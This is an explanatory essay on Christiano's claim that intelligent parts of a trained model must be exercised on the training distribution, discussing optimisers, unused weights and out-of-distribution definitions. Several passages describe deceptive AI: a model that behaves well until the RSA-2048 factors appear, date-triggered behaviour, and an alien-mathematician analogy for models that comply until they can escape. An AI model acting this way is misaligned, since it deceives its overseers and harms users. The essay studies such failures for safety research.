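# Must a model's intelligence be exercised on its training distribution, and does that limit how far it generalises?

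## The claim and where it comes from

How far an AI model's abilities carry over to inputs unlike its training examples is an old question in machine learning. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, claimed that if some part of a trained model behaves intelligently, that part must have been doing something during training, because the pressure to perform well in training is the only thing that made the model intelligent. This claim limits where a model's competence can come from, but it does not by itself limit where that competence works. Readers have often misread it as saying that a model cannot behave intelligently in unfamiliar situations.

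Suppose a developer trains a translation program only on contracts, and a user then gives it a love letter. Christiano's claim implies that any skill with grammar the program applies to the letter came from the contracts. We would need other evidence to know whether that skill is good enough for love letters.

### How training shapes a model

In machine learning, a model is a program that turns an input (a sentence, a photograph, a chess position) into an output. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions or more. In a neural network, the kind of model discussed here, most parameters set how strongly one simple computing unit influences another. Their values start out more or less random, and training changes them, so programmers do not choose them directly.

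Training needs a score. In prediction tasks the score is the loss, a number that is high when the output is bad and low when it is good. If a language model has to predict the next word of a text, for instance, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent is the standard way to bring the loss down. At each step the algorithm works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss and how steeply, and then moves all the parameters a little in that direction. In symbols:

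θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L(θ) for the average loss on the training examples, ∇L(θ) for the list of slopes (the gradient), and η for a small step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training repeats the step many times. L includes only training examples, which matters for Christiano's claim because it means the algorithm changes the model's behaviour on other inputs only as a side effect.

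Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward. The model acts, a judge or program scores the result, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions with high scores become more likely. With neural networks, these adjustments are usually gradient steps too, so the claim also covers reinforcement learning.

The training distribution is the probability distribution over inputs from which a model's training examples come, across all stages of training. For a chatbot, this includes the text used in the first, general stage and the conversations and tasks used in later stages. Deployment is the model's use after training. An input or task is out-of-distribution if the training distribution never or almost never produces it. It is always useful to specify in what respect it is new. The love letter above has a new subject and tone, but much of its grammar also appears in the training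 data.

### Good averages and rare disasters

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when success on examples carries over to new cases, gives guarantees only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich (2025), in slides on machine learning for safety engineering, noted that the error can be arbitrarily large if the inputs in operation concentrate in a region that the training data covered poorly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a well-known research agenda that Christiano co-authored, described five practical research problems concerning accidents, including robustness when the distribution of inputs shifts after training.

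Christiano's post "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance" was published on 1 February 2018 and later reposted on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It argues that a powerful system might do irreversible damage before anyone can retrain it. Besides good average performance on the training distribution, developers therefore need assurance that the system will never fail too badly, even with small probability or on new distributions. Christiano thought this was hard enough to be one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built by roughly present-day methods might prove impossible. The post made no new proposals, and Christiano was an outsider to the technical areas it surveyed.

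Average loss can hide rare disasters even when the distribution does not shift. If a model behaves badly on one in ten million inputs, its average loss may be almost the same as that of a model without the flaw. Gradient descent then has almost no signal for removing the flaw, and testers will probably never find it. But a service that answers a hundred million queries a day would encounter it about ten times daily.

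How much comfort does a clean record in training give? *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that came out of research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, contains a simple calculation. Let the model have some fixed probability p of behaving acceptably on each input. Suppose it has behaved acceptably on all n training inputs and will face m inputs in deployment, independent of one another and from the same distribution. If every value of p seemed equally likely at the outset, then after n good results the probability density of p is (n + 1)pⁿ. Averaging pᵐ over that density gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) as the chance that deployment passes without incident, which leaves

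m/(n + m + 1)

as the chance of at least one unacceptable act. With a million training inputs and ten thousand in deployment, that is about 1%. With a million of each it is about one half.

The assumption about p is cautious, and real models may do better. The other assumption is optimistic, because it requires that nothing in the inputs reveals whether the model is in training or in use. Even the date could reveal this. A model whose behaviour depended on the date could perform perfectly in training and terribly afterwards, and the formula would not apply.

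The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano later founded, has continued to work on the problem. Its 2024 paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team, the people or programs that search for inputs on which a system fails, as a process that generates inputs. The paper discusses how to estimate the probability that this process produces an input with a catastrophic result. That probability can be above zero even when the red team finds no such input. Here too, a shift between distributions makes the estimate harder to use.

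### Malign and benign failures

In the post, Christiano separates failures into two kinds. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it meets a novel situation it does not know how to handle. It may behave erratically, or an attacker who has found the weakness may exploit it, as happens with ordinary software. Benign failures can still be very dangerous when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, but they do not push the world in any consistent direction. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case.

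In a malign failure, the system stays competent and uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful in pursuit of a goal nobody intended. These failures systematically favour whatever such systems tend to pursue, at the expense of human values. Christiano considered them an existential risk even in a world with no other dangerous technology, but he also judged them less likely than benign failures and possibly avoidable altogether.

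The line between benign and malign errors can blur. Christiano's example is a system that first predicts what a person wants and then searches through all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If ordinary incompetence made the prediction slightly wrong, the search would find the strategy that best satisfied the wrong prediction, and a benign error would have malign effects. Christiano hoped to sharpen the line by building systems that aim to be corrigible (roughly, open to correction by the people in charge) instead of aiming to find the best possible action, but he called that hope highly speculative.

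Christiano also framed the goal in terms of acceptable behaviour, in a passage that *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes. Acceptability has to meet two conditions. First, developers can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour must not make a hard training problem much harder. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, as does failing to do anything interesting, so most benign failures would be acceptable too.

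The idea of a malign failure counts against the reading that models are unintelligent outside their training distribution. If they were, novel situations could produce only benign failures, and much of the danger that worried Christiano would disappear. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explicitly describes the opposite possibility, in which a model's ability to search for good actions carries over to new inputs but the objective that guides the search does not.

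### Three families of technique

All three approaches in the post work better with an overseer considerably smarter than the model in training. Christiano hoped to get one through amplification, in which a person is helped by many copies of an AI model so that the combination outperforms any single copy. Such an overseer could look at an input and an output together and recognise a malign failure.

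In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail catastrophically, and developers train the model on those inputs. In verification, they look for a mathematical proof that no input makes the model behave badly. In transparency work, they examine the computation that produces the model's outputs to predict when the model would fail.

Proofs about large networks are extremely hard to produce, and it is unclear what exactly they should prove. Adversarial search runs out of time. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The thirtieth would then take about 34 years, and the failures the search had missed would still occur in the real world, which is far more complex than any training procedure.

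Some failures may be impossible for any search to find. In an example of Christiano's, a model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. No adversary could trigger the bad behaviour without factoring the number, but somebody may well publish the factors while the model is in use.

### The passage on transparency

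Christiano made the claim while discussing transparency, and introduced it with a story that he conceded was odd. In the story, aliens have run human evolution to breed a mathematician, and now set some of the resulting humans to work on alien mathematics. Judging by behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that these humans faithfully solve any problem they are given. Looking inside their heads could reveal that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently at the first chance of escape. Christiano expected the same pattern in messier, more realistic cases. If a model would fail malignly under certain conditions, then "there is some sense in which" it must be testing for those conditions during training.

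Christiano argues that transparency looks much more promising for finding malign failures in models trained by gradient descent than for finding benign failures, or for finding failures in arbitrary models. His reason is that a malign failure has to draw on the model's intelligence, and if gradient descent produced the model, "its behavior can only be intelligent when it is exercised on the training distribution". In other words, a part of the model that "never (or very rarely) does anything on the training distribution" cannot be intelligent.

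Christiano infers that a malign failure must, again "in some sense", use a code path that already runs on training inputs, but under conditions that now make it behave badly. In programming, a code path is the sequence of instructions a program follows on a given input. Neural networks don't literally have code paths, but the RSA-2048 example illustrates the metaphor. To do harm skilfully once the two primes appear, the model needs some skill at planning, and on Christiano's account it can have that skill only because planning was useful on ordinary training inputs. So although the primes never appeared in training, the model was already planning there and, in some sense, checking for the primes. People who want to find the danger can therefore start from what the model does on its training data, which seemed to Christiano much more tractable than analysing the model in the abstract.

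The claim concerns models produced by gradient descent, so it does not cover a model to which an attacker has added parameters by hand. The words "or very rarely" extend it to parts that are used only rarely in training, but Christiano does not say how rare is too rare. He also warned that the whole discussion was "extremely subtle" and that without more precision it would be "very easy for us to go wrong".

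Christiano revised the post as "Worst-case guarantees", but eight days later the Alignment Forum published the older text, from 2018. The older wording caused a misunderstanding there. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, took the argument to assume that models generalise badly, and Christiano replied that it did not. In his reply, Christiano referred to "parts of your model that exhibit intelligence", which makes his meaning clearer than the original sentence does. His claim is that if a part of a model trained by gradient descent behaves intelligently, that part was exercised on the training distribution. He rejects the stronger reading, that a model cannot behave intelligently on inputs outside the training distribution. The post does not define "part" or "exercised", and the strength of the claim depends on what both words mean.

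## What it means for a part of a model to be exercised in training

The strength of the claim that an intelligent part must do something on the training distribution depends on what counts as doing something. The weakest condition is that the part is active, meaning it computes something other than zero on training inputs. A stricter condition is that its activity changes the model's output. The strictest is that the change in output also changes the loss or the reward.

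A part of a model can be active without changing the output, for example if a later component always multiplies its signal by zero. A part can also change the output without changing the loss. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities (Kar, 2026, *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*), so a part that did only this wouldn't affect the loss. Reinforcement learning leaves more room for such parts. If a program rewards a model only for the final number in an algebra problem, a part that makes the written working friendly or curt may have no effect on the reward.

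A part of a model is exercised in training if its activity on training inputs affects the model's outputs, and so the loss or reward. Christiano's reasoning depends on this effect because gradient descent responds to nothing else.

Researchers usually test for such effects by ablation, which means switching the part off, often by setting its activity to zero, and measuring how much worse the model does. The size of the gradient is a poor substitute because it reflects only the effect of small changes in the weights, and late in successful training it can be close to zero for a part the model depends on heavily. Automated estimates of importance can also mislead. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used such estimates to identify the components that five language models relied on for six tasks. On Boolean logic problems, the estimates picked out much the same components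 across examples, yet ablating them did little more damage than ablating a random set of the same size.

### A branch that never runs

A small model with two branches shows why a part needs to be exercised in order to learn:

y = a(x; θ) + g(x)·b(x; φ)

Here x is the input and y is the output. Branch a has parameters θ, and branch b has its own parameters φ. The gate g is a number that multiplies what b computes. Suppose g is 0 on every training input and 1 on some trigger that never appears in training, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048.

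Let ℓ(yᵢ, tᵢ) be the loss on training example i, whose correct answer is tᵢ. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of the average loss L over n examples with respect to φ is

∂L/∂φ = (1/n) Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂yᵢ) · g(xᵢ) · ∂b(xᵢ; φ)/∂φ

Every term in the sum contains g(xᵢ), which is zero, so the gradient is zero even if the model makes large errors and b computes something on every input. The update φ ← φ − η∇L therefore leaves φ unchanged. However long training runs, b keeps its random starting weights and will almost certainly do nothing intelligent when the trigger opens the gate.

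Most training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step to keep them from growing too large. For branch b, decay is the only thing that happens:

φ ← (1 − ηλ)φ

where λ sets the strength of the decay. With a learning rate η of 0.0003 and λ of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.00003. After 100,000 steps they have about 5% of their original size, since 0.99997 to the power 100,000 is roughly e⁻³. These are realistic values. The language-model recipe in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) uses both, although it lowers the learning rate gradually to a tenth of its peak. On that schedule, 100,000 steps would leave about 19%. In either case decay multiplies all the weights by the same number, so it adds no information about any task.

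The derivation assumes that the gate stays shut, but in a real network, training may adjust the gate too. If b's random output is slightly useful on some training input, and the gate is a smooth function of its own parameters, then opening the gate slightly lowers the loss, so gradient descent will open it. b then receives a gradient and can learn, so it becomes competent by being exercised, as Christiano's claim requires.

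### Unused weights in real language models

Released language models contain weights much like branch b. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each one in an input table that holds a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. If a token never appears in the training text, the model never uses its row, so the gradient for that row is exactly zero. *Fishing for Magikarp*, a 2024 paper on finding such tokens, noted that weight decay would then drive the row towards zero.

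*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked this against OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training corpus is public. The paper found 251 input rows with sizes close to zero. Of these, 250 had sizes between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, which fits the few trillionths that the decay formula predicts from the model's published training schedule. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the corpus, while tokens that did occur had rows between 0.11 and 0.60 in size. The sample is a tiny share of the 5.13 trillion tokens in the training schedule, so it cannot prove that the 251 tokens never occurred. The similarity of the row sizes is better evidence that they didn't, because rows that had received gradients at different times would have ended up at different sizes.

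Weight decay limits the size of weights in regular use without wiping them out, because gradients keep replenishing them. In the training run that *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents, some of the attention weights (which govern how the model combines information from different places in the text) stopped growing after roughly 120 to 180 billion tokens, as gradient updates and weight decay came into balance.

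Some developers exempt the input table from weight decay. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, explains that decay had made the rows too small. Without decay, an unseen token's row keeps its random starting values, which are no more useful than decayed ones.

A model also has an output row for each token, which it uses to score possible next tokens. Softmax gives every token some probability at every step, and the loss falls when wrong tokens become less likely. Even a token that never occurs therefore receives a gradient on its output row at every step, as *A Deafening Silence* (2026) sets out, but that gradient only trains the row to keep the token improbable.

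Many models use one table for both input and output. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 repositories of open models, looking for near-zero input rows that ordinary text could reach. They found such rows in 67 of the 190 repositories with separate tables and in none of the 101 with a shared table. In shared tables, the output gradients keep the rows at a normal size, but that does not make them good inputs, since they were never used as inputs during training.

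### How rare is too rare

How rarely a part of a model can act and still become intelligent depends on the length of training. In a run of ten trillion tokens, a part that acts on one token in a million acts ten million times, and even one that acts on one token in ten billion acts a thousand times.

The spacing of those uses matters as well. If a part acts on a fraction p of tokens, independently of one another, a batch of B tokens includes at least one use with probability

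1 − (1 − p)ᴮ

Everett and Paquette (2026) use this formula in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*, a theoretical study of parameters that receive gradients only occasionally. With batches of about half a million tokens, a part used on one token in a million receives a gradient in about 41% of steps. A part used on one token in ten billion receives one about every 19,000 steps on average, and weight decay at the constant rate above would shrink its weights by about 44% between uses. The part may therefore learn much less from a thousand uses spaced this far apart than from a thousand close together.

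Under plain gradient descent, the average push on a part also shrinks in proportion to how seldom the model uses it. Most language models are trained with Adam or a close relative, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined the method by keeping two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of g². Leaving out a correction that matters mainly early in training, each step is

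m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η·m/(√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old values decay in the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a branch never runs, g is always zero for its weights, so m stays at zero and Adam doesn't change them either.

How fast a faintly active branch learns depends heavily on the optimiser. If the gate in the two-branch model were one thousandth on training inputs instead of zero, plain gradient descent would train b about a thousandth as fast as with the gate fully open. Adam could train it at nearly full speed, because multiplying every gradient by a constant multiplies m and √v by the same constant and leaves their ratio unchanged. This stops working once gradients fall well below ε, whose default is 10⁻⁸. A steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ would produce a step of about 1% of the usual size. A part trained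 with Adam can therefore learn from a very small effect on the loss if the effect is consistent and its gradients are not far below ε.

Adam also responds strongly to isolated gradients. Kingma and Ba calculate that if a parameter's gradient has been zero at every earlier step, its first nonzero gradient can move it by up to η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂). With their default values of 0.9 and 0.999, this is about 3.2 times the learning rate, compared with a usual limit of about one. The parameter keeps moving in the same direction while m fades, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate. With β₂ at 0.95, as in the recipe above, the total is about six times.

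The experiments mostly agree that Adam helps with rare material. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that plain gradient descent made less progress than Adam on rare classes, even in a simple linear model trained on random data. But Adam has a bias of its own. Kar analysed what happens to the predicted probability of a rare token, which gets a small downward push at most steps and a large upward one when it occurs. Just after an occurrence v is at its largest, so Adam scales down the upward push more than the downward ones that follow. In Kar's simplified model, for a close relative of Adam and a token that occurs at regular intervals, the size of the bias depends on

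κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB)

where q is the token's frequency and B the number of tokens in a batch. With β₂ at 0.95 and half a million tokens per batch, a token with a frequency of one in a million ends up with about 98% of the probability it should have. At one in a hundred million, it gets about 4%. Simulations with random intervals gave an even stronger bias for the rarest tokens. This mechanism needs the small opposing pushes between occurrences, so it does not apply to a part whose gradient is exactly zero when it is not in use.

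The choice of optimiser also affects how well a model learns from rare examples. In a test of factual learning, *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon, a newer optimiser, learned rare items quickly, while Adam showed a persistent gap between rare and common ones. There is therefore no single frequency below which a part of a model cannot learn.

Exercising part of a model many times does not guarantee competence either. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. In one run, 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the training text, and a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each about 3,000 times. It could still recall almost none of the facts. In shorter runs, accuracy began to rise only once the share of biographies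 passed 30%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity: a small model lowers its loss more by using its parameters for web text until the biographies become common enough to be worth storing. Larger models needed a smaller share. The same kind of sudden transition occurred in a reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line. These results don't contradict Christiano's claim that exercise is necessary for intelligence, because he does not claim that any particular amount is enough.

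### Shared weights and shared circuits

The two-branch model is easy to analyse because each branch has its own weights. Suppose instead that both branches use the same parameters:

y = a(x; θ) + g(x)·b(x; θ)

With the gate shut, no gradient reaches θ through b, but the gradient through a still changes θ, which b also uses. If b repeats most of a's computation and reverses the answer at the end, b will become more competent as a does, even though b has never affected an output in training. This is not a counterexample to Christiano's claim if a part is any portion of a trained model that carries out an identifiable computation, whether or not it has its own weights, because the computation b shares with a was exercised in a, and only the reversal was not. It would be a counterexample if "part" meant a branch in the diagram.

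Trained models share computations between tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the open model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds six and eight, as in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle on which it represents the months. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays and hours.

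Feucht and colleagues traced much of this work to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer's MLP block, the component that processes the information at each position in the text. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block instead cut it only to 86%. When they moved internal activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February, and when they moved activity from the August question into a sum, it answered 14. On some questions about months that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had computed the right sum by this stage but failed to convert it back to a month.

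Training on plain sums exercises these neurons, which the model also uses for calendar questions. A researcher who looked only for calendar questions in the training data would therefore underestimate how much practice the neurons had. But the experiment examined a finished model, so it does not show how much of the skill came from sums and how much from dates. Feucht and colleagues also caution that other models may work differently.

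How much sharing researchers find between tasks depends on the size of the components they examine. Li and Subramani compared the circuits for their six tasks, where a circuit is the set of components that produces a particular behaviour. They first used large components, namely whole MLP blocks and attention heads (which carry information from one position in the text to another). By one of their two methods, the circuits for two different tasks had on average 56% of their combined components in common. Ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. When they used individual neurons instead, the circuits barely overlapped, and ablating a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 percentage points more damage than ablating another task's. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical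 example.

If a part is a whole MLP block, almost any text exercises it, so Christiano's claim is true but not very informative. If it is a set of neurons, the claim is more informative, but the set may change from one question to the next. Which parts are identified also depends on the method. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find the large-component circuit for a single task, the two circuits overlapped by 23%, less than the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks.

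The same component can do different jobs in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about which points in a small network were connected, then changed the question but not the facts. In two of the models, they also edited the internal activity at an early stage so that the model read a different fact, without changing the written instruction. The same attention heads then responded to different facts and affected later components differently. A head's activity in training is therefore weak evidence about what it can do in another role. To apply Christiano's claim to such a head, a researcher has to establish which computation it carried out on the training inputs.

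## What counts as the training distribution

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution in at least five situations, and a model may do well in one and badly in another. Adding whole numbers can illustrate all five, because a researcher can write down the entire training distribution. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained very small language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written as strings such as 49+07=056.

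### Five ways for a sum to be unfamiliar

The mildest case is an input that is merely new. Suppose a developer trains a model on 8,000 of the sums, picked at random, and tests it on the other 2,000. The model has never seen the test sums, but the training distribution was as likely to produce them as any others, so they are in-distribution. Success on them proves little, because column addition needs only 200 rules and a random sample of 8,000 sums contains all of them. Each rule turns two digits and a carry into a digit and a new carry. In Shintani's analysis, a simple program that looked up these rules in the training sums solved every held-out sum.

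If the training distribution never produces sums of three-digit numbers, those sums have zero probability under it. Research on length generalisation usually calls such inputs out-of-distribution. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for instance, trains models on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and counts anything longer as out-of-distribution. Low probability is harder to define than zero probability, because it has to describe a region of inputs rather than a single input. Suppose each training example contains two numbers, each with a random length from 1 to 16 digits. Any particular pair of 16-digit numbers then has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻³⁵, yet one example in 256 is a pair of that length. Two million training examples would include about 7,800 such pairs, so the model would get plenty of practice with inputs like the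 test pair, even though that exact pair would almost certainly not be among them.

A three-digit sum is also a new combination of known elements, since it needs only the 200 rules that two-digit sums already contain. Shintani's basic model solved 92% of the two-digit sums but only 0.02% of three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds. It also solved only 0.08% of the old sums when Shintani padded them with zeros, as in 049+007=0056, which changed only the layout. Models trained on both layouts solved 44% of the padded sums but still none of the three-digit ones, so the new layout and the new combinations were separate obstacles.

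Which elements count as known depends on the learner. In another of Shintani's tests, a program that used digit rules exactly as they occurred in training solved 9% of the sums. A program that also treated 3+5 and 5+3 as the same rule solved all of them.

A sum can also look familiar when its correct answer has changed. Many experiments on addition use numbers written backwards, with the units first. In that notation 12+19 is 211, because 21 + 91 = 112, but a model trained on ordinary notation would answer 31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard terms. Covariate shift, such as a move to longer sums, changes P(X), how often each input X occurs, but not P(Y | X), the relation between the input and its correct answer Y. Concept shift, such as reversed notation, changes P(Y | X). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives an example from ordinary language, in which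 a word that used to express dislike becomes slang for something good.

Papers use the term "semantic shift" differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses it for a change in some hidden factor, such as an instruction, that the input may not clearly reveal. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that process images and text, uses the same term for correct answers that never occurred in training. Hidden factors, such as which notation the writer of "12+19" had in mind, are also a practical problem. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) argue in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that established methods of correcting for a shift deal only with its observable part.

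Finally, an input can be new to the model as a whole but produce familiar inputs for its internal parts. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, to add numbers of up to 16 digits. Models trained only on this task failed on longer sums. The researchers also trained models on addition together with two related tasks that went up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where the carries fall. In the better runs, these models could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, but accuracy stayed low beyond that. They had never seen a 25-digit sum, but they had been trained on its components at that length. Long inputs alone did not help, since a task that only required copying the first number gave no such benefit.

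The effect varied widely between runs that differed only in their starting weights. When transfer was better, addition and its related task tended to rely on more of the same attention heads. This is a correlation, but it fits the explanation that the tasks shared parts.

Christiano's claim is about this last kind of familiarity, because it concerns which parts of the model were exercised in training. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, an online discussion of the claim, raises the same possibility, that a situation may be out-of-distribution for an agent but not for the components that do its specialised work.

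### How the definition changes the result

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests on kinds of material missing from the training data. In one series, they removed every material containing a given chemical element, trained a model on the rest, and used it to predict the formation energy of the removed materials. The best model appears to generalise impressively to new chemistry, since for 85% of the elements its predictions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in formation energy.

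Li and colleagues then checked where the test materials fell in the model's internal representation. About 76% of the magnesium materials lay in regions that the training data covered well, although that data contained no magnesium. For oxygen, 87% lay outside those regions, and the predictions for these materials were almost useless. More training data also affected the two groups differently. When the model was trained on materials with fewer than five elements and tested on materials with five or more, 92% of the test materials lay inside the covered regions, and larger training sets steadily reduced the error. For hydrogen, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million examples made the error about five times larger. Depending on which of these two tests they ran, a researcher could have concluded that scale improves out-of-distribution generalisation or that it harms it.

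The boundary between covered and uncovered regions is partly a matter of choice. Li and colleagues drew it on a two-dimensional map of a space with many more dimensions, using a threshold they chose. Predictions for some materials inside the boundary still had large errors.

### The convex hull and the word "interpolation"

Many people say that neural networks can interpolate but not extrapolate. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) takes literally a common definition of these words, under which a model interpolates if a new input lies within the convex hull of its training inputs and extrapolates if it lies outside. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

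With inputs of many dimensions, such as images with thousands of pixel values, almost every new input lies outside. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball, and a short argument shows why the hull is so small. Take N training points pᵢ in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, centred on the origin. If x is a weighted average of these points, then x·x is the same weighted average of the products x·pᵢ, so at least one pᵢ must satisfy

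x·pᵢ ≥ x·x

For a given pᵢ, the points x that satisfy this form a smaller ball, whose diameter is the line from the origin to pᵢ. Its radius is at most one half, so it fills at most 1/2ᵈ of the original ball. The hull lies inside N such balls, and therefore

P(new point lies in the hull) ≤ N/2ᵈ

With 100 dimensions and a trillion training points, the probability is less than one in a quintillion. The training set would have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to keep the probability from approaching zero.

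Real images show a similar pattern, although they are not spread evenly through a ball. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network that represented each image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as 512 numbers, and they kept a random selection of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Image classifiers are often accurate on test images outside the hull, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside it is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, on this definition, generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even if the distribution does not shift.

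In the addition example, whether a sum counts as extrapolation depends on how it is represented. As a point in the plane, (49, 7) lies well within the square of numbers from 0 to 99. But a language model receives characters, and the simplest encoding represents each position in the string as a row of zeros with a single 1 to mark the character. A weighted average of strings has a 1 in a given place only if every string in the average has a 1 there, so no string is an average of other strings. In this encoding, every sum or sentence that was not in the training set is extrapolation. If "outside the training distribution" meant outside the convex hull, the stronger reading of Christiano's claim would already be false.

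*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) defends the older view that networks interpolate. For example, a new point between two training points on a curve lies off the straight line that joins them, and so outside their hull, but it would lie between them if the curve were straightened. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to do something like this with the activity of 128 neurons in image classifiers. It could compress the activity to between four and eight dimensions and still preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

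With 16 dimensions, about half the test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images, but distance to the nearest training image predicted correct classification better than whether an image was inside the hull. The experiments used small networks and two simple image collections, but Bonnasse-Gahot agrees with Balestriero and colleagues that hull membership is a poor guide to generalisation. Theorists also use "interpolation" in a different sense, saying that a model is in the "interpolation regime" when its training loss is zero. The claim that a model only interpolates therefore has no definite meaning without a stated space and measure.

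### When training has many stages

Current language models go through pre-training on a very large and varied body of text, then mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully selected material, often with more mathematics and code, and then reinforcement learning. If stage s supplies a share wₛ of the training inputs, the overall training distribution is

p(x) = Σₛ wₛ pₛ(x)

An input can be common in one stage of training and absent from another. For example, pre-training may include many love letters, while a later reinforcement-learning stage devoted to mathematics includes none. Love letters are then out-of-distribution for the later stage but not for training as a whole. Christiano's claim concerns all of training, since a part of the model may have become competent in any stage.

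Outsiders usually cannot find out what this mixture contained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers out of 100 for openness, found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Researchers therefore often can't tell whether a test is new to a model. They can't infer this from poor performance, because if inputs count as out-of-distribution when a model fails on them, then models fail out-of-distribution by definition. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), they used machine-written children's stories that they expected to contain no spelling mistakes, then added mistakes to create inputs that were new to the model.

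Knowing what is in the corpus would still not be enough. Cai and colleagues took a small language model at different points in its pre-training on text and code and taught each version to add numbers written backwards. Before this teaching, the model could do almost none of these sums, but versions with more pre-training went on to generalise to longer sums. Searching the corpus for reversed addition would not reveal this benefit of pre-training.

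In reinforcement learning, the model produces some of its own training data. The developer supplies problems, the model writes attempts, and everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for its next word. The distribution of inputs therefore depends on the model's current parameters and changes with every update. A method enters the training distribution only when the model starts to try it, and until then the model gets no practice in it.

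*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a model can extend its training distribution with data it generates itself, although the method was repeated fine-tuning on the model's own answers instead of reinforcement learning. The model first trained on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. In each later round, it answered 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, then trained on its unchecked answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. If only the sums that people supplied count as the training distribution, the model generalised from 16 digits to 100, but if its own answers count too, it never had to go much more than one digit further at a time. On harder tasks such as multiplication, errors built up unless Lee and colleagues filtered the answers.

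The label "out-of-distribution" is even less specific for agents that act in an environment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several things that may have changed, separately or together: the starting situation, what the agent can observe, how the environment responds to its actions, and the reward.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

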